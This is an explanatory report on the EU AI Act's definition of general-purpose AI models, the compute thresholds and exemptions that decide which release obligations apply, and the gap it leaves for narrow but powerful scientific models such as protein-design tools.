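# Legal definitions of general-purpose AI as a trigger for release obligations

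## What the EU AI Act asks of a released model, and why the definition comes first

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but Chapter V deals with AI models themselves and places duties on whoever makes a model available in the EU. These are release obligations, which a developer owes because other people can get the model through a website, a paid interface or a download.

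Chapter V applies only to "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that designs proteins may be excellent at one science and useless for anything else, but the ability that helps a chemist find a drug could also help someone make a toxin. People who study these laws disagree about whether the laws should cover such a program, and even about whether the current wording already does.

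### Models, systems and weights

The Act distinguishes between a model and a system. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in its FAQ that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, a chat website is a system, and the trained network behind it is a model.

The network consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and remove its safeguards. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot get the copies back. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on a company server and let customers send queries to it.

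Both routes count as release. The Act's term is "placing on the market", meaning the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and free supply counts too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads Chapter V, list uploads to a public repository next to programming interfaces, chatbots and physical copies. A company that uploads its model to somebody else's repository is still the "provider", the party that owes the duties, and it makes no difference whether the company sits inside the EU. (Models built and used solely for scientific research fall outside the Act.)

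Biological and chemical models work on different material from chatbots, and many cannot answer a question in English. A protein is a chain of amino acids of twenty common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. DNA needs only four letters. Developers train a biological model on millions of these strings by hiding some of the letters and having the model predict them. The finished model takes in a sequence and might produce the probability of each letter at each position, an estimate of how much a mutation would damage the protein, or a new chain that no organism makes. Other models take in a sequence and produce the three-dimensional positions of the atoms, and some chemical models take in the structure of a small molecule and predict how toxic it is.

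### Counting training compute

Some of the Act's lines depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small chunk of training data, about a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The network first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. In a protein model of the same design, a token is usually one amino acid, and the same arithmetic applies.

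The Commission's guidelines give examples of training compute for unnamed models. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but takes more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Either way, the Commission wants an estimate that is accurate to within 30%.

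For the Act's upper tier, a provider must count the compute it spent generating private synthetic training data, including samples it discarded. In distillation, where a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a "parent" model, the provider can leave out the compute that went into the parent. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than one would expect from its compute figure.

### The two tiers

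The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model. *Article 53* of the Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for this documentation. The provider must also give separate documents explaining the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their own products. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documentation for ten years.

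Article 53 mostly requires documentation. A provider must record the evaluations it ran, but the article does not require it to find out whether its model could help someone hurt people.

That obligation arrives in the upper tier, for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour;
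- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission's summer 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents first among the risks. This matters a great deal for biological models, but Chapter V requires only providers in the upper tier to look for dangerous biological capabilities.

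A model can enter the upper tier in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 51*. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which means matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. By the formula above, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses that line at about 17 trillion training tokens. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model below the line has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

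A provider that expects to cross the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it may argue at that point that its model is less capable than would be expected from its training compute. It can't leave the upper tier by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what upper-tier providers are required to do.

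### Open release and the open-source exemption

The Act allows open-weight release in both tiers. In the lower tier, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt the provider of a qualifying open-source model from both sets of documentation and from appointing an EU representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The European Commission's *Recital 104*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, explains the split. Published weights and architecture already give outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. They reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects still apply.

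The exemption does not apply in the upper tier, because openness can replace a technical manual but not a risk assessment. An upper-tier provider that publishes its weights must meet every obligation in Articles 53, 54 and 55. The Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a risk or recall a model from the market, but a recall does not reach copies that others have already downloaded. A provider planning an open-weight release would therefore be wise to do most of its risk work before the upload.

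"Open-source" here is much narrower than "open-weight". The licence has to let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider has to publish the weights together with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. According to the European Commission, a release loses the exemption if the licence

- limits use to research or non-commercial purposes;
- forbids users to pass the model on;
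- demands an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Charging for the model also disqualifies it, and the guidelines define charging broadly. A model is disqualified if it is free for academics but not for companies, or if people can reach it only through a provider's site that carries paid advertising. The provider may still offer optional paid support.

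The guidelines call for use "without any restrictions" beyond credit and the sharing of changes on similar terms, but they also allow specific, proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. They also allow checks on users' identities, if the checks don't discriminate unfairly. A developer could probably forbid weapons work in its licence and keep the exemption. A laboratory that releases a general-purpose AI model "for research use only", perhaps for the same safety reasons, would lose the exemption and have to provide the full documentation.

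Open weights also let other people change the model. Someone who downloads a general-purpose AI model and trains it further on, say, virology papers does not usually become a provider. The guidelines set the threshold for becoming one at a third of the original model's training compute, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. Below that threshold, the duties stay with the original provider, who may know nothing about the new version.

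### Dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The duties in both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

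The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as the same model. A version released today under a new name may therefore still have until August 2027, if the model it was developed from was on the market in time.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the duties on general-purpose AI models unchanged. The delay reported in the news applies to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the definitions of a general-purpose AI model, high-impact capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's updated versions of Articles 51 and 53 also carry no amendment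 marks. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 53 to 55. The closest is a set of extra enforcement powers for the AI Office. After the amendment came out, *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gave August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

### The gate

A model must meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model to fall into either tier. Article 51, which sorts models into the upper tier, begins with the words "A general-purpose AI model shall be classified" in the European Commission's edition. A model outside the definition therefore cannot be placed in the upper tier, however dangerous it is.

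A hypothetical protein-design model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have used ten times the compute threshold for the upper tier. But the compute presumption in Article 51(2) and the Commission's power of designation both cover only general-purpose AI models, so neither would apply if the model is not one. A warning from the scientific panel would not change this, because it leads only to a designation.

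The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers only general-purpose models. Article 3(65), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". If a narrow scientific model helped someone start an epidemic, the harm would be enormous but would not count as a systemic risk under the Act.

If a model does not meet the definition, its provider has no obligations under either tier. The provider needs neither a risk assessment nor a copyright policy, and the open-source exemption is irrelevant because there is nothing to be exempt from. The provider of a modest general-purpose chatbot therefore has more duties under Chapter V than the provider of the most capable toxin-design model would, if that model could only design toxins.

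The rest of the Act does little to close this gap. Its rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on what the provider intends a system for. They cover certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and specific uses in eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Protein and molecule design is not among them. A diagnostic product built on a biological model could well be high-risk, but a general protein-design tool for laboratories most likely is not.

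If a biological model does meet the definition, its provider must fulfil the lower-tier duties as soon as it places the model on the market. The Commission could then move the model into the upper tier even if its training compute were far below 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission would first have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

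## The view that breadth of capability should be the trigger

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI systems by their provider's intended purpose, as the rules for high-risk systems still do. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, list this heavy reliance on intended purpose as one of the draft's shortcomings.

The method fails for a model with no fixed use. The developer of a large language model can truthfully say that it has no particular purpose, and a customer can then make it screen job applicants with a paragraph of instructions. Even when a developer states a purpose, users may be able to put the system to other uses. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had customised GPT-3, an early OpenAI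 language model, for fantasy role-playing. With the right prompts, players could get the game to do anything GPT-3 could do.

### The case for regulating by breadth

If a model's use can't trigger release obligations, the obvious alternative is to regulate the model itself. Defenders of this approach had several reasons for starting with models that can do many things.

One model can underlie many products. If a language model handles some languages badly, every tutoring app and customer-service bot built on it may inherit the problem. The developer can fix it once, while hundreds of customers would each have to find it and work around it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the European Parliament aimed in 2023 to deal with such harms early in development, whatever the final application.

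The customers also lack information. Suppose a small firm pays for access to a language model and uses it to build a tool that screens job applicants. The firm must now meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but it can't find out what data the model learned from. In its June 2023 version of the Act, the European Parliament justified placing duties on the developer by citing the customer's lack of control over development and the resulting "power imbalance". Under that version, a developer that offered only online access would normally have had to keep cooperating with its customers for as long as the service ran.

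The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, had reached a similar position. Its draft (Council of the EU, 2022) would have let the Commission set rules on what makers of general-purpose systems must tell firms that build high-risk products with them. In a 2023 note comparing the two texts, the Council described both institutions as trying to share responsibility more fairly among the companies involved.

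The best argument for breadth, at least against a law that lists dangerous abilities, is that such a law can cover only the known ones. Uuk and colleagues point out that even the people who trained a model may not know everything it can do, and that some abilities appear only when a user happens to type the right kind of input. Breadth is visible earlier, and a model that can do more things is more likely to have an ability nobody thought to test.

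A defender of the breadth rule can answer that the older method still works for a model with one fixed use, because regulators can look at the product. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) read the final Act this way in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, noting that the rules for high-risk systems still affect models without a general purpose, if only indirectly.

So lawmakers added the breadth rule to cover models that a law about intended use had missed, not to identify dangerous ones. A protein-design model can fall outside both rules, because it has a fairly definite use and that use isn't on the high-risk list. The arguments above support regulating broad models, but they don't imply that a narrow model like this one is safe, and they are rather weak reasons for leaving narrow models unregulated. Some of them even apply to the protein model, since a laboratory that builds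 on somebody else's model also depends on the developer to know what was in the training data.

### From the Council's draft to the final wording

The Council of the EU's first definition, in 2021, covered systems "able to" perform generally applicable functions. By May 2022 the Council had changed this to systems "intended by the provider" to perform them. The change brought back the problem the new category was supposed to solve, since a provider could stay outside the category by claiming a narrower intention.

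The member states kept the phrase "generally applicable functions" in the position they adopted in December 2022, which Uuk and colleagues reproduce. The position listed image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation as examples, and added that a general-purpose system could be used "in a plurality of contexts".

This definition was broad. A program that only turns speech into text could probably have qualified, because many products need that function. "Pattern detection" describes most of machine learning, so a protein model might have qualified too, if its provider had intended it for general use.

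In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. It placed the main duties on "foundation models", which it defined as models "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The duties now applied to the model itself, before anyone had made a product from it. They were also heavier than those in the lower tier of the final Act, because the developer of any foundation model would have had to assess and reduce its risks.

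Recital 60g of the Parliament's text would most likely have excluded the speech-to-text program, because it left out models built for a narrower set of applications that could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The stated reason was their "greater interpretability", which makes their behaviour easier to predict. That description fits a small program that sorts photographs, but not a protein model with billions of weights, which is about as hard to interpret as a language model of the same design.

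The words "broad data" would have been a more serious obstacle for biological models. A collection of protein sequences can be enormous, but it contains only protein sequences. A developer could still have pointed to recital 60e, which allowed a foundation model to work with a single type of data.

Rules for general-purpose AI were among the most disputed subjects in the negotiations, which ended in a deal on 8 December 2023. As Gstrein and colleagues note, the final text no longer has a separate category of foundation models. Article 3(63) covers an AI model that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream products.

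For biological models, this wording helps in two ways and hurts in one:

- The condition about broad data has gone, so training on one kind of data no longer disqualifies a model by itself.
- The words "designed for" have gone too. A model that turns out to be general counts, even if its developer had planned something narrower.
- The model must now be capable of performing the tasks competently, whereas under the Parliament's version it was enough that people could adapt it to them.

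The last change matters because biologists often fine-tune a pre-trained model for each new task. Such a model easily fits the phrase "can be adapted", but it is debatable whether it is "capable" of the task before fine-tuning.

### Article 3(63), piece by piece

The law firm Freshfields divides the definition into four parts and notes that the Act never defines its first term, "AI model". The gap is common. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, screened 896 academic papers, and found that definitions of an AI model are few and scattered. Some documents define a subtype, such as the general-purpose model, without first defining a model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture.

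The distinction between models and systems could decide cases in biology. A protein-design package may contain one network that proposes a shape, another that finds a sequence for that shape and a third that checks the result. If each network is a separate model, each is narrow. The package as a whole can do much more, but it would be a system, and Article 3(63) applies only to models.

The definition covers a model "including where" its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Self-supervision means training a model to predict hidden parts of the data, so the developer doesn't have to label anything. The word "including" makes this an example, so a model trained in another way can still be general-purpose, and self-supervised training alone doesn't make a model general-purpose under the article.

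The Act does not define "significant generality" or make clear whether the phrase adds anything to the "wide range of distinct tasks" that follows. Lawyers usually try to read a statute so that no phrase is redundant. They could do so here by taking "generality" to mean reach across different fields and "range" to mean the number of tasks. Under that reading, a protein model that predicts structures, scores mutations and designs enzymes might have the range but not the generality.

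"Competently" sets a minimum quality. Uuk and colleagues illustrate the need for one with a simple autocomplete program, which could in theory finish a complex report but would do it badly. Without a minimum, almost any text predictor could be said to perform a long list of tasks. But the Act doesn't specify the standard. Competence could mean doing as well as a trained person, as well as the best specialised software, or just well enough that somebody would pay for the result.

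The phrase "wide range of distinct tasks" includes no number and no rule for telling tasks apart. Translating French and translating German could count as one task or two, as could predicting the shape of an antibody and predicting the shape of an enzyme. This report discusses the many proposed solutions later.

The integration requirement is probably the easiest to meet. It must be possible to build the model into a variety of downstream systems or applications, even if nobody has done so yet. Open weights make integration easy. A capable protein model could go into software for drug discovery, industrial enzymes and crop research, which seems to count as a variety, although the Act doesn't specify how different the applications must be.

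The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers both downloads and online services. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but only during that stage. The closing lines of the EU AI Act's *Recital 97* (2024) make clear that the duties apply once the model is placed on the market.

The Act does define "placing on the market" and "AI system". It defines none of the words that measure breadth.

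### Recitals 97 to 99

A reader looking for more detail has to turn to the recitals, as the European Commission does in its questions and answers on the definition. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* stays close to the article and bases the definition on what a model does. The "key functional characteristics" it refers to are the model's generality and its ability to perform many tasks competently. It mentions large training datasets and several training methods only as typical of such models.

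The EU AI Act's *Recital 98* uses a model's size and training as evidence of its generality. A model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, "should be considered to display ..." and to perform a wide range of distinctive tasks competently. The recital creates no presumption either way for smaller models, so the 600-million-parameter language model in the Commission's guidelines could still be general-purpose.

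A protein model with three billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on hundreds of millions of sequences, appears to meet every condition in recital 98. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model most often cited in this debate, exceeds the billion-parameter mark many times over. Recital 98 sets no condition on the kind of data, so a model that can't process language can still count as significantly general. A weather model of the same size would also count if it had learned by filling in missing parts of old weather maps, even though it can only predict the weather.

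Recital 99, however, gives large generative models as a typical example because they allow "flexible generation of content" that suits a wide range of tasks. It mentions text, audio, images and video, but not protein sequences. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a developer or regulator could add them. But the recital's reason seems to fit protein sequences less well, because enzymes, antibodies and toxins are all proteins, while text can be anything from a contract to a recipe or a computer program.

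Some scientific models generate no content. A large model that takes in a molecule and returns a toxicity score is one example, so recital 99 gives no reason to classify it as general-purpose. It still counts as general under recital 98 if its developer trained it by self-supervision on enough data.

Strictly speaking, the two recitals do not conflict, since a typical example doesn't exclude untypical ones. A large language model fits both, so the negotiators in 2023, who were thinking mostly about chatbots, did not need to choose between them. A large model trained on something other than language forces that choice. The recital on size and training method covers it, but the recital on output suggests that the law was not meant for this sort of model.

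The confidence expressed in Recital 98 probably comes from language models. Uuk and colleagues cite research in which new abilities appeared as models grew, so that a model with 100 billion parameters could do things that one with a billion could not. As of early 2023, they wrote, the evidence covered "at least large language models". Larger text models plausibly gain breadth because people write about nearly everything, so a network that gets good at predicting text has to learn a little about nearly everything. Protein sequences, by contrast, hold a lot of information about biology but not about unrelated subjects such as contract law.

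The Parliament's condition about broad data would have filled this hole, because size together with broad data is a reasonable sign of breadth. The negotiators dropped the condition from the article, and it does not appear in recital 98 either. The recital is therefore a decent rule of thumb for models trained on text and an unreliable one for everything else. Someone who wants large biological models inside the Act can certainly cite it. But if a particular model turns out to do only a few things, Article 3(63) and recital 97 both point the other way, and the article is the part that binds. (The Commission later built its own test from training compute and a short list of outputs.)

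### Too broad, too vague

The first complaints were about breadth. Days before the Council's vote, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) objected that regulating general-purpose AI so widely went against the Act's risk-based approach, in which duties depend on how dangerous a use is. Uuk and colleagues thought the Council's wording might even cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They also cite a 2022 survey of EU start-ups by Andreas Liebl and Till Klein, in which 45% of the firms said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition and another 13% weren't sure.

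The firms were judging themselves against wording that the negotiators later replaced, so those figures, which would otherwise be alarming, don't describe the current law. The new wording resolved most of the complaint about breadth, because a simple linear regression does not display "significant generality" on any sensible reading.

It did much less to reduce vagueness. In April 2023 ALLAI (2023), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, wrote that the meaning of "general purpose AI" was still under discussion, and in some ways it still is. Gstrein and colleagues call the final definition "rather general" and expect it to need more interpretation. They also suspect that lawmakers accepted it because it was flexible.

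Uuk and colleagues describe a more precise rule, which Moës proposed in 2022. The EU would publish an official list of tasks, and a system would count as general-purpose if people could reasonably expect it to carry out a broad range of them, perhaps ten or more, without substantial modification. A provider could check its system against the list to see whether it qualified.

The usual reply is that the list would soon be obsolete. Uuk and colleagues argue that new products keep creating new tasks, so some authority would need specialist staff to keep the list up to date. Developers would also have a reason to design or describe their systems to stay just under the threshold.

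The Council's own examples support this reply. The member states adopted them on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The list included question answering and translation but not writing computer code, which has since become one of the most important uses of language models. It ended with "and others", which kept it from going out of date but also made it vague again.

Still, the reply works better against a list in the article than against lists in general. The EU can put a list in an annex and let the Commission update it without a new law. The 2021 draft defined AI this way, until lawmakers moved the definition into the main text. Gstrein and colleagues think the move made the law easier to understand and more democratic, but also harder to keep current.

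An annex would also have forced someone to decide whether predicting a protein's shape and designing a new protein belong on the list, and whether they are one task or two. General wording let lawmakers postpone that decision. They could have revisited it in 2026, when the *Digital Omnibus on AI* reopened Article 3 for definitions of safety components and company size, but they did not change point 63.

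## The Commission's test: training compute plus the ability to generate language or images

Article 3(63) does not make clear to developers which models it covers, so the Commission, which alone enforces Chapter V, issued guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Under their indicative criterion, a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

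### Why compute, and why language

The European Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check, because many developers have to work out for themselves whether the obligations apply to them.

The Commission rejected a list of tasks, which Moës had proposed in 2022, because general-purpose models have too many capabilities and uses to list precisely. It also decided against testing models directly. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which sought comments on an early version of the criterion in April 2025, described benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as too immature to classify models reliably. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using benchmarks in future.

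The Commission was left with the signs of generality in the recitals. Recital 98 mentions at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data", but doesn't specify an amount. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the Commission could use one number in place of two. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality but calls it the most suitable approach at present.

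Compute measures only how much calculation went into training. A developer can use 10^24 FLOP to train a network that can only play chess. So the Commission added a second condition, based on recital 99, about what the model can produce. Both written and spoken language count, and written language includes computer code.

The European Commission puts language first because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It adds that no other modality, meaning no other kind of input or output, "confers such a wide range of capabilities". As a comparison between chatbots and image generators, this is hard to dispute. But the guidelines offer no measurements to support the claim, and it only ranks the modalities. Other modalities could give less breadth than language and still give enough to meet the definition. (Whether a protein sequence is itself a kind of language is a separate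 dispute.)

The Commission says that image and video generators typically have a narrower range of uses than language models, but it includes them because they can turn a text prompt into a wide range of visual outputs. This standard differs slightly from the one for language models, since it counts the variety of things a model can make rather than the tasks it can do. Pictures of a cat and a cathedral, for example, are very different outputs, but making them is arguably the same task.

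Sound fared worse. Recital 99 lists audio next to text, images and video, but under the criterion audio counts only if it contains language.

### What 10^23 FLOP means

The formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, also gives the amount of data at which a model of a given size crosses the line:

tokens ≈ 10^23 ÷ (6 × parameters)

To meet the criterion, a model with one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens, one with 10 billion needs about 1.7 trillion, and one with 100 billion needs about 170 billion. The "large amount of data" in recital 98 is therefore smaller for larger models under this criterion.

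To justify the number, the European Commission estimated the compute behind eight widely used models of roughly a billion parameters, without naming them:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | not given | 10^23 |
| C (language) | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
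| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H (language) | 1 billion | not given | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Recital 98 and the Commission's criterion seem to classify Models A and C differently. Model A has almost four times as many parameters as the recital 98 threshold, and most people would consider its 3.3 trillion tokens a large amount of data. This suggests that it is general-purpose under the recital, but it doesn't appear to be under the Commission's criterion. Model C is too small for the recital's rule but still meets the Commission's criterion.

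The figure for Model H also looks odd. The Commission calculated it from 370,000 hours of chip use, assuming that the chips ran at half their peak speed. The formula implies that a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the table. Perhaps the chips ran much more slowly than the Commission assumed, or the training involved work that the formula leaves out. If Model H was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the formula would give about a third of the Commission's figure. The two accepted methods may therefore give results that differ by far more than the 30% error the Commission allows.

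Model B reached the threshold after 200,000 hours on A100 chips, an older type of AI processor. That equals a thousand chips running for a little over eight days. A student is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, but a moderately well-funded company could.

### How 10^22 became 10^23

In April 2025 the AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which a one-billion-parameter model crosses when trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. It described 10^22 as the typical training compute for models of that size, but by July the Commission was describing 10^23 as typical.

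Most of the difference came from a change in the sample. The draft's reference models were three language models, at 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and an image model at 1.2 × 10^23. The final list leaves out the two smallest and adds six larger ones. In a footnote, the European Commission explains that non-commercial groups, such as academics and research non-profits, had trained the smaller models for research only. It considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

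The Commission's approach is a reasonable way to decide whom to regulate, since the Act exempts models built and used solely for research, but a poor way to find out where generality begins. A billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens can do the same things whether a university or a company trained it. The threshold is roughly the amount of compute that developers of widely used small models were using for training in mid-2025. The Commission did not test whether models just above the threshold perform a wider range of tasks than models just below it.

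The change benefited developers of small models. Freshfields noted that fewer models would presumptively qualify than the draft had led people to expect.

The Commission also gave the test less legal weight in the final guidelines than in the draft. The draft set a rebuttable presumption, so a text or image model above the compute threshold counted as general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary, and one below it did not. The final guidelines call the test an indicative criterion and don't say who has to prove what.

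### The worked examples

The European Commission applies the criterion to ten hypothetical models. Only one, a language model trained on a broad range of internet text with 10^24 FLOP, counts as general-purpose.

Three of the others fail the criterion, and their narrow abilities confirm the result:

- a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP that can't competently perform a wide range of tasks;
- a model that plays chess or video games;
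- a model of weather patterns or physical systems.

The remaining six meet the criterion, but the Commission excludes them if they can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, increase image resolution, fill in damaged parts of images, generate music from prompts and lyrics, or generate sound effects.

Nine of the ten models were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but eight of those nine are not general-purpose. Training compute therefore barely distinguishes broad models from narrow ones in the Commission's own examples.

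The music model meets the criterion only because it sings, since the Commission treats sung lyrics as speech. The sound-effects model also meets it because it can produce speech, though not well enough to stay consistent through a short conversation. The criterion apparently sets no minimum quality, and competence matters only when the provider goes back to the definition itself.

The example about image resolution appears to contain a drafting error. The Commission says that an upscaler meets the criterion, but the criterion requires a model to generate images from text, and an upscaler starts from another image. The April draft accepted any image output, so the example is probably left over from that version. The error doesn't change the result for upscalers, but it leaves some doubt about how strictly to read the list of outputs.

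The Commission's closest example to a narrow scientific model is its example about weather and physical systems. Such a model fails the criterion whatever its compute, because it generates neither language nor images from text. But the Commission treats this as confirmed only "if" the model can perform just a narrow set of tasks. It doesn't discuss a scientific model that performs many different tasks within its field.

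The consultation draft came closer to that question with the example of a model trained only on computer code with 10^23 FLOP. The AI Office suggested that the model's provider could rebut the presumption because coding is "a narrow set of tasks". Programming includes writing new software, finding bugs and translating between programming languages, so officials were apparently willing to treat a whole field as narrow despite the variety of tasks within it. By that reasoning, a model that did many things within biology would also have been narrow. The final guidelines drop the example without explanation. They state that text includes code, which brings a large coding model within the criterion, but they don't say whether coding still counts as a narrow set of tasks.

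### Exceptions that only let models out

Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that meets the criterion is "exceptionally" not general-purpose if it lacks generality or can't perform a wide range of tasks competently, and a model that fails the criterion is exceptionally general-purpose if it has generality and can perform a wide range of tasks competently. All six exceptions that the Commission works through are of the first kind.

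The draft included the example of a model trained only on speech, with benchmark results similar to those of text models. The AI Office concluded that the model should count as general-purpose even though it generated neither text nor images. The Commission then added speech to the criterion, so the model no longer needed an exception, and did not replace the example. Developers and regulators therefore have no official example of the evidence that would qualify a model with some other kind of output as general-purpose.

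The lack of an example matters because providers classify their own models. A company that sells transcription software has a good reason to argue that its model falls outside the definition, and it can do so in one sentence. A company whose model doesn't meet the criterion has no reason to argue that it should owe duties anyway. The AI Office could make that argument, or a firm that builds products on the model could lodge a complaint under Article 89(2) of the Act.

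Either of them would have to argue from "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks", the undefined terms that made guidelines necessary. The criterion gives a quick answer for an ordinary chatbot, so people will rarely need to return to those terms. But if a large model produces something other than language or images, the criterion gives only a starting assumption that the model falls outside the definition.

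### What the test has going for it

The criterion is easy to apply. A start-up that trains a language model with two billion parameters on two trillion tokens can calculate that it used 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. Unless the model is unusually capable for its compute, the company doesn't need to commission tests or ask a lawyer what counts as a distinct task.

The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen defended the guidelines by saying that legal certainty would help companies "from start-ups to major developers" to innovate with confidence, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

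Another advantage is that a developer can estimate compute from its training plan, months before there is a finished model to test, and begin the documentation early. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, criticise compute thresholds but acknowledge that developers can measure compute objectively, that outsiders can verify it, and that it correlates with performance in language models. They also point out that industry had asked for specific, measurable thresholds.

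### Compute as a proxy for generality

Meyers and colleagues object mainly that the criterion departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should describe what a product does and leave the choice of technique to its makers. Such a law is less likely to go out of date. They consider Article 3(63) largely neutral because it mostly describes a model's abilities. The Commission then replaced this test of abilities with one based on how the developer trained the model.

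A proxy like this wrongly includes some narrow models and misses some broad ones. The worked examples already address narrow models trained with a lot of compute. Broad models trained with little compute are harder to catch, and Meyers and colleagues expect techniques such as distillation, better training data and fine-tuning to produce more of them.

The counting rules make this problem worse. In the lower tier, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters. Suppose a company trains a one-billion-parameter model on three trillion tokens of text, much of it written by a far larger model. The Commission would count about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the small model, however much compute the larger model used to write the text. The small model may be able to answer questions on hundreds of subjects, but it would still need an exception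 to count as general-purpose.

A distilled model's legal status may also depend on who made it. As Meyers and colleagues read the guidelines, a distilled model is part of the original model's lifecycle if the original provider made it or had someone make it, but not if an unrelated company did. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have different legal statuses.

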